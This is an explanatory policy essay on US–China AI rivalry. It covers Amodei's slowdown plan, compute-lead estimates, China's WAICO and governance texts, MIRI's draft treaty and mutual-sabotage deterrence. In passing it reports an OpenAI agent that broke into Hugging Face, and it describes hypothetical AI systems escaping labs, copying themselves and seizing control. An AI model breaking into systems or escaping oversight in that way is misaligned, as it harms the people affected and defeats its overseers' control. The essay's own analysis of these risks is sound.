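A slowdown's effect on the American lead also depends on what is delayed. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies keep building but release each new model six months later, Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the real gap may even widen. Amodei's waiting period could have the opposite effect, because it would restrict a developer's use of its own new model. If the company had already released that model to customers, a Chinese lab could learn from it while the developer's own use was restricted. Delaying the release by the same 60 to 90 days would fix this, but the company would lose sales.

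### Widening the gap

In a passage TechRadar quotes, Amodei says he wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against distillation. His company had already set a target in May. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

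In one scenario, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed the loophole that lets Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres, curbed distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and army, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world.

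The target for the lead happens to match the "extra year or two" that Amodei later asked for. Judging by Anthropic's compute figures, a one-year lead looks possible and a two-year lead ambitious. Anthropic cites a study projecting that America will have about 11 times China's AI compute if Washington tightens its controls. IFP estimates that a ratio of 16 to 1, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months. If each doubling adds the same 3¼ months, a ratio of 11 to 1 gives a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require a ratio of roughly 170 to 1.

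Both the compute ratio and its conversion into lead time are uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio closer to 7 to 1. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold advantage at one to two years, which would make Anthropic's whole range achievable. Anthropic also argues that a compute advantage compounds, because better models help to design their successors. If so, the lead could grow faster than the chip ratio suggests, but only while those models are free to do research, which Amodei's waiting period would restrict.

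Timing is also awkward, because American developers could not extend their lead at full speed and slow down at the same time. If export controls cut Chinese developers to half speed, American developers could continue at full speed and add six months to their lead each year, or slow to half speed and keep their existing lead for as long as the controls worked. Amodei's fear of a dangerous swarm within a year is a reason to slow down before the lead has grown.

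Anthropic also wants a large lead because it thinks safety talks with China have the best prospects when America is far ahead. America would have more to offer and to withhold, and its companies would feel less pressure to skip tests. Beijing would probably see a worse deal, however, because if China accepted a speed limit while two years behind, it would be promising to remain two years behind. It might still accept if the alternative were to fall further back. But export controls may also make it less willing to trust any offer, and it has already rejected Amodei's essay. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics raises a worse possibility, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

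### Self-interest, cost and ambition

Alberto notes that some critics read the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. There is also reason to suspect a commercial motive in the proposals themselves. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown among today's leaders would tend to keep them in the lead. Anthropic would also gain from rules that hurt its cheaper competitors. In June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

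Anthropic's measures against distillation may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, though a company might accept that loss to keep competitors from copying its product. Amodei's interest in the company is a good reason not to take Anthropic's word for the size of the lead or the danger of distillation. But the central calculation does not depend on Anthropic's claims, and if anything, the estimates from Epoch AI and IFP indicate that his plan would be harder to carry out than he suggests.

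Others think the plan would give up too much of America's lead. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. His estimate of the gap is fair, but it doesn't rule out a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to delay the main milestones by two to four weeks. Astral Codex Ten calls the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That may be true of testing and reporting, but it can't be true of a slowdown long enough to give Amodei his year or two, which would erase the lead Sacks describes unless China slowed as well.

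ChinaTalk answers him partly with an argument about compute. If doubling compute is worth about three months of progress, American labs could give up half of their compute and lose only about a quarter of the 13-month lead that IFP attributes to it. But this calculation is based on past progress, and if AI has begun to speed up AI research, a month lost now may matter more than a month lost in 2025.

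Lifland objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover, and that Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

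In Part 2, published the day before Lifland's post, Amodei ruled out a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on China. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

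Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If a year of intense work would be enough, a wider lead might provide that year, and it makes sense to strengthen America's position before talking to Beijing. If alignment will take five or ten years, none of the estimates above suggests a lead that long, and building one would use up time for negotiation. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can show how long it will take, and a government that doesn't know would be unwise to leave talks with China until last.

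The Toda Peace Institute doubts that a coalition of democracies is the right place to start. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond the coalition. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance in AI capability, and it would give a body seen as legitimate beyond any one group of states the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

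## Beijing's case for open development under shared global governance

The Chinese government's more basic objection to a coalition of democracies is that China would not be in it. Since 2023, Beijing has proposed that every country should be free to develop AI, that developers should share their technology, and that governments should agree on common rules through the United Nations. It accepts that AI could slip out of human control, but its main proposals do not include slowing AI development.

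### What China proposes

China first set out this position at length in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), then added detail in the ministry's 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Xi (2026) repeated most of the same themes in *Full text*, his speech opening that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

In the Initiative, China asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The Action Plan, however, gives more weight to development. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and most of the others are about building and using more AI, including data centres, training data, industrial uses and public services.

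China wants the UN to be the main place where governments settle the rules, and it backs the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI. A country with no AI industry has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, but no say in what American companies agree among themselves. But in the Initiative, China also asks for decisions by consensus and a "gradual approach". Under strict consensus, any government, including China's, could hold up a rule it disliked.

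China also wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". The reference to social systems rules out a group limited to democracies. Xi promised poorer countries 5,000 training places over five years, or ten per country per year if divided equally among a hundred developing countries. He also promised a weather warning system for 30 countries, and centres for applying AI, to be built with six regional and international groups.

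Open models are probably worth more to these countries. A university in Kenya can download an open-weight model, adapt it to Swahili, and keep running it even if the developer's government later turns hostile. Openness may also help safety. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued on a panel in Paris in February 2025 that open models make problems easier to find and fix. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the same panel, replied that they are also easier for criminals to misuse. Both effects are real, but a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Beijing has kept the option of restricting sensitive models, since the Action Plan supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources".

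Finally, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but American chip export controls fit the description. In July Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *Waico* took as a rebuttal of American policy. But China has not opposed such measures consistently. In 2025 it restricted its own exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products.

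### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed a new body to carry out this programme, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the WAICO treaty article by article. Its purposes are to make AI available to everyone, create a non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the gap between countries with and without it, and address its risks together. WAICO would match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, train officials and engineers, encourage open-source projects, and help members align their rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian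 AI.

A Council of all members makes WAICO's decisions, supported by a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so China could in principle lose a vote in the organisation it founded. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and their money does not distort WAICO's purposes, so an AI developer could help fund the body that writes standards for its products.

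Any state may apply to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. The first signatories include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most of South-East Asia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). The organization had 38 founding members by early November. The Business Times noted that none of the original 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

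The treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so, according to Xinhua. Russia's government accepted it later that month in a decree carried by Vesti, a Russian state news service. The Russian site Klerk reported that both the treaty and the Russian decree took effect on 26 November, but it named no third country that had ratified, so it is unclear whether the treaty is in force.

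WAICO is not yet fully operational either. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning commission, said China was still setting up the organisation, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The same month, Iranian officials attended a meeting in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* called WAICO's first summit. They proposed an ethics department and asked for affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and models.

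China has pursued the same programme through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in 2025, and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of the group. At least six BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement. In July 2026, Xi proposed one of his six application centres for BRICS. It would help members use AI but would not set limits on its developers.

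### Freezing an unequal start

Amodei would like China to slow down along with the United States, but he would also keep American chip controls in place. China could easily object that this is unfair. Xi made a similar argument about help for poorer countries when he said that countries should "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", though he did not mention a slowdown.

American companies reached the frontier by using as many of the best chips as they could buy. A country that is behind can normally try to catch up by moving faster than the leader. A limit on the pace of development would remove that option, and export controls deny China the hardware that might have made up for it. China would therefore lose its best chance of catching up, while the United States would only have to slow down somewhat.

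A treaty that applies the same percentage limit on compute growth to every country could leave China further behind the United States in absolute terms. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has 10%. If a treaty let each country expand its compute by half and both did so, then for every 100 units in the world at the start, the United States would go from 72 to 108 and China from 10 to 15. The ratio between them would still be about 7 to 1, but the gap would grow from 62 units to 93.

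India set a precedent for refusing such a bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India has never joined because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

But the argument is much stronger against speed limits than against ceilings, since a ceiling would stop American developers first and let Chinese ones catch up. Export controls would delay that, though probably not forever. A Chinese government worried that limits would lock in inequality could offer to accept a ceiling in exchange for an end to chip controls, but its main texts on AI governance contain no such offer.

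It is also less clear that a slowdown would hurt the poorest countries. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs close to $900 million of chips on the assumptions used earlier, so a limit on runs of that size would not stop anyone in Togo from training a model. Togo would have to wait longer for better free models, because these tend to follow the frontier. But an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou could break into the computer systems of Togo's hospitals, and Togo would have fewer engineers to remove it than the United States or China. How Togo's government should weigh the delay against this risk depends on how likely it thinks an escape is.

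### Loss of control in the Chinese debate

Xi told the Shanghai conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the phrase at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

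Arcesati is not convinced that Xi means what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broad meaning that included preserving human judgment and power. She sees one sign of a more technical worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks of AI, since inherent risks could include flaws in how developers design their models.

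Some Chinese scientists have been much more explicit. In July 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Three scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They argued that governments should be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems that show worrying abilities, which goes well beyond anything in the Initiative or the Action Plan.

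Other scholars stay closer to the official line. Liang wrote in *Column*, an article Xinhua distributed in August 2025, that the Action Plan reflected "broad international consensus" and would add momentum to AI development and governance worldwide.

Diplomats and security officials have raised the subject too. At the same Security Council meeting as Zeng, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. In 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a safety framework whose list of future risks includes AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. Neither Zhang nor the committee proposed an international limit on how capable a model may become.

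Chinese companies have their own reasons for caution and for speed. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference where Xi gave his warning.

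Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that Chinese companies could move away from open models because rising training costs mean they need the revenue from closed models, and because stronger models are more dangerous to release. Arcesati mentions press reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open models, but cannot tell whether officials fear misaligned AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Official policy has not changed so far. In November Wang said that China would "unswervingly" promote open-source AI.

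Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, links Xi's new emphasis to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, she says, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, and rules on particular uses seemed enough. As Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has begun to discuss safety more seriously, partly because a country that wants to lead has to engage with what others fear. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

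Lu's account implies that Chinese leaders worry more about frontier risks when their own companies are close enough to create them. If Lu is right, that is a problem for the plan to bargain from strength. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when China is far behind, but a large American lead might make Beijing less interested in safety even as it gives Washington more to bargain with.

### What would bind a developer

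China's proposals contain nothing that would stop a developer from training a more dangerous model. The Initiative says developers "should" keep AI under human control, and the Action Plan says governments "need to explore" ways of tracing AI services. Neither text includes a threshold, a deadline or a penalty. Chinese developers do have binding duties at home, but Beijing sets these unilaterally, and Lu describes its requirements for the underlying models as modest.

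WAICO could change this in theory. Magliveras thinks it could produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But the functions he lists do not include inspecting laboratories or punishing members, and most of the world's frontier developers work in countries that have not joined. A strict WAICO rule on frontier models would therefore bind Chinese companies and few other frontier developers. China has little reason to propose one unless the United States accepts something similar.

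China's main texts are just as vague about monitoring. The Initiative calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but it doesn't specify who would do the reviewing or what they would inspect. The wording would fit a Chinese regulator, a UN agency or an American inspector, and it could cover things as different as a company's records and the chips in its data centres. In the Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech, Beijing does not offer to declare its chips or admit foreign inspectors, and Washington has made no such offer either. Beijing's insistence on national sovereignty suggests that it would resist both.

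The most useful proposal for an actual negotiation may be the "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" that China suggests in the Action Plan's twelfth point. If a laboratory in Shanghai tested whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, Brazil could accept the result without repeating the test. The two countries would first have to agree on what to test and how, and Brazil would want some assurance that the laboratory had not been lenient with a Chinese company. This is close to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected from the American dialogue with China. But it would mostly reveal what finished models can do, and a government would learn almost nothing from it about whether a rival was secretly training a stronger one.

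### Influence over the Global South

Critics think China cares less about governing AI than about winning over the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described the vision Xi presented in Shanghai as a challenge to American dominance. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI products while the popularity of China's open models gives it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

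Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its own political preferences. Taiwan is building a language model from local government data and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to reduce its reliance on Chinese models. In principle, this is the kind of culturally distinct AI that Xi praised in his speech, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. She adds that China's claim to be a developing country becomes harder to believe as its economic power grows.

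The best reply to these critics is that most governments have no frontier laboratory and see few better offers than China's. Schaefer concedes that it is more attractive than most, because many countries cannot afford the leading American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United States also seeks influence. Bessent wants to spread American practices and values worldwide, and Washington's own supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, is meant to reduce reliance on China.

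A country's dependence on China will also vary with what it adopts. An open-weight model keeps working after a quarrel with Beijing, as long as the user has the chips to run it. A Chinese-run data centre, with Chinese engineers and a contract for updates, is much harder to replace. Standards can also create dependence. If 38 governments buy only AI that meets specifications written in Shanghai, foreign companies will have to meet them to sell to those governments, and WAICO will have gained power without any right to enforce its rules. This could be good or bad for safety, depending on whether the specifications include serious tests.

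Schaefer said in July that she would not believe WAICO was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries signed. The additions from late July, such as Togo, Sudan and Iran, do little to broaden that range. In November China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States would presumably have had one vote, the same as Laos. Within days, Trump gave a speech in Shenzhen against "globalist regulation".

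## The case for verified limits agreed between Washington and Beijing

A fourth camp wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on limits that would stop developers from building an AI system that nobody can control, and to check that both countries keep them. Neither Beijing's proposals nor the White House accord would stop developers from building one. The camp's central argument is that such a system would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. A government could therefore be harmed by its own country's success in the race, so each gains from a limit as long as the other keeps it too.

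### A race that both countries can lose

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, begin with the fear of losing to the other side. They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with ten miles to go, should probably run, but two people who are level at the start should call the race off if they can. Likewise, a truce makes more sense the closer the United States and China are in AI.

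Goldstein and Salib accept that AI may be a race with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI helps build better AI. A clear leader then has good reason to keep racing. But when the two sides are nearly tied, extra effort gains little because the opponent can match it.

This argument is weaker if the American lead is six to nine months. The danger of losing control partly offsets this, because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. Suppose a government values winning at +1, a cancelled race at 0, and being dominated or losing control of AI at −1. Let *c* be the chance that somebody loses control, and *q* the chance that this government wins if nobody does. Racing is worth (1 − *c*)(2*q* − 1) − *c*, which is better than cancelling only if *q* is above 1 / (2(1 − *c*)). If *c* is 10%, a government needs a 56% chance of winning to justify racing, and if *c*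 is 25%, it needs 67%. The two governments' chances of winning add up to 100%, so both can think racing is better only if at least one is overconfident.

Suppose a government gives itself an 80% chance of winning the AI race and thinks that, compared with stopping, winning would be as good as being dominated would be bad. If it thinks losing control of AI is as bad as being dominated, it should keep racing until the risk of losing control reaches 37.5%. If it thinks losing control is five times as bad, it should stop at about 11%.

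The case for a truce therefore depends on how likely leaders think a loss of control is, and experts cannot give them a confident estimate for systems that don't exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task.

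Goldstein and Salib propose a joint frontier AI laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive and equal control. Both countries would get the strongest systems at the same time, and each would need to know that the other had no better system in secret. They mention New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent for such transparency, though they admit that its verification has broken down. A joint laboratory would reduce the fear of domination only if it stayed at the frontier, and it could lose control of what it built there.

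### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

Some Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed that AI development needs limits. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares this effort to the 1955 call by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell for scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons.

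The scientists recommended red lines for AI development at their 2024 meeting in Beijing, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed misalignment. The London Declaration of 2026 is mostly about misuse. Its signatories expect that within a year, people with little technical skill and no state backing will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that now require a state. They treat loss of control as a later challenge.

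Rival governments can cooperate against criminals and terrorists without giving up anything they want for themselves. The London Declaration may therefore be easier for them to act on than the 2024 red lines, but it offers less support for limits on their own developers. Xiao (2026) likewise argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In a Chinese-language essay, CISS, the Tsinghua security centre where Xiao is deputy director, suggests starting with misuse and describes the obstacles as more political than technical. It also mentions reports that an open Chinese model from Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face.

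Some of these scientists have official standing in China. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi help lead the country's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On 30 April 2026, Xue and American scholars jointly warned about existential risk at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). But the Chinese government's main texts on AI governance still contain no red line for developers.

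### A draft treaty, clause by clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the advance of AI, has gone much further than red lines. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty of 15 articles with commentary. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity (the White House uses "super intelligence" in a different sense). They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

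Any state could join, but the United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body. New decisions would need both countries' votes, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

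The draft sets two main training thresholds for new models. The last column shows how long training would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster an owner could keep outside a monitored facility.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing | A week to two years |
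| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is three times the ban's threshold and 300 times the level at which monitoring begins. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would also have been banned. With the chip prices and speeds assumed earlier, a developer could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days with about 290 chips, or $9 million of hardware. The ban would therefore affect many companies well behind the frontier.

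Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay in place. Governments would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the council could cap production. Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted work from banned training, which is a separate technical problem.

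Members would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as banned or allowed under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised applications would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

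**Enforcement.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. Members of the proposed agreement would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. If sanctions failed and credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree not to treat these as aggression. A member could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling its large clusters.

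Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. The treaty might preserve that lead at first, though, because American companies could keep using their best models while Chinese developers could not legally train equivalents. Beijing could object, as it could to a speed limit, that the rules would keep China behind.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would give governments powers they could abuse. It would concentrate AI hardware in known places and require officials to track researchers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is many decades away would see a surveillance system with no fixed end date, run partly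 by an authoritarian government.

The treaty would also concentrate power in a council of two states. Kenya, for example, could recommend an amendment, but the council could ignore it, and could amend the treaty without Kenya's vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and could admit other powerful states later. Beijing would still have trouble explaining this arrangement to the countries it has promised an equal say.

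A halt would also make everyone forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar point about chip restrictions, accusing American policymakers of ignoring what advanced AI could do for Chinese healthcare and green technology. Existing models and specialised research would reduce the loss from a halt, but stronger general models might make discoveries that these could not.

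The burden of a halt depends largely on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready for decades, though they think even five years might reduce the risk substantially. Some AI companies hope to need less time by having AI systems do alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

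### Whether governments can police research

Without the research restrictions, the training limit would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the limit would no longer apply to it. If the treaty slowed research to a quarter of that speed, the limit would hold for about 17 years. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself.

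Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agencies might miss a few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers. They propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum, and they expect most researchers to obey the law anyway.

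AI systems that do research make limits harder to verify. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If they were, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used finished models, which Scher and colleagues had warned would be more invasive and might become impossible.

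### Building the brakes first

The employees who signed the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This is much less than a treaty, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause. The signatories include Amodei, who signed before publishing his own three-step plan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

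In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter for separating preparation from intervention. People can support building the tools without believing it is time to use them. This helps explain why so many signed, but it also limits what their signatures prove. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

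Most objections to the draft treaty have less force against this request to develop verification tools. Developing them would not delay a medical discovery or authorise an airstrike. A government that decided in 2028 that it needed a limit might not have time to invent a way of checking it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring devices on chips would take two to five years. But governments could misuse the tools, and tools for tracking chips would not solve the problem of policing research.

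The letter's signatories ask for an international effort, but their statement doesn't mention China or specify who would take part. Tools that worked only in American data centres could slow American companies, but they could not control the pace of frontier AI development worldwide.

### Restraint through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the two countries can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could either dominate it or escape control. Each would sabotage such a project, and because each expects this, neither would try to build one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and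 believe it already exists.

In one account of how a conflict could escalate, governments would start with espionage, then secretly spoil training runs, for example by tampering with data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Developers could bury their data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

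Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armies want the abilities that would trigger one and each side would suspect the other of secret work. The MIRI draft partly answers these objections, since it includes both inspections and the threat of force. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, along with data centres far from cities and a clear understanding of what each step of escalation means.

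The two proposals differ more in what would justify an attack. An unauthorised training run above 10^24 FLOP would break a written rule under the draft, whereas MAIM makes a project a target as soon as any rival considers it too dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that is hard to miss. MAIM requires a government to act before its rival finishes, using whatever its spies have learned, so it might attack a harmless project or wait too long. If Amodei is right that AI progress has accelerated since the summer, the threat of attack does not seem to be restraining American developers much.

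*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but argues that covert sabotage may stop working if AI improves surveillance and developers become very resistant to cyberattacks. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to develop better cyberweapons. But they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists, who may soon have some of the cyber capabilities of states if the London Declaration is right. A company that keeps terrorists out will also be harder for Beijing or Washington to sabotage.

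### The risk of war

The Cairo Review argues that uncertainty about how close a rival is to a decisive breakthrough could provoke pre-emptive attacks on data centres. Like FP Analytics, it also raises concern about a possible Chinese move against Taiwan. These risks are a reason to agree limits rather than race, and to worry about any plan that relies on sabotage.

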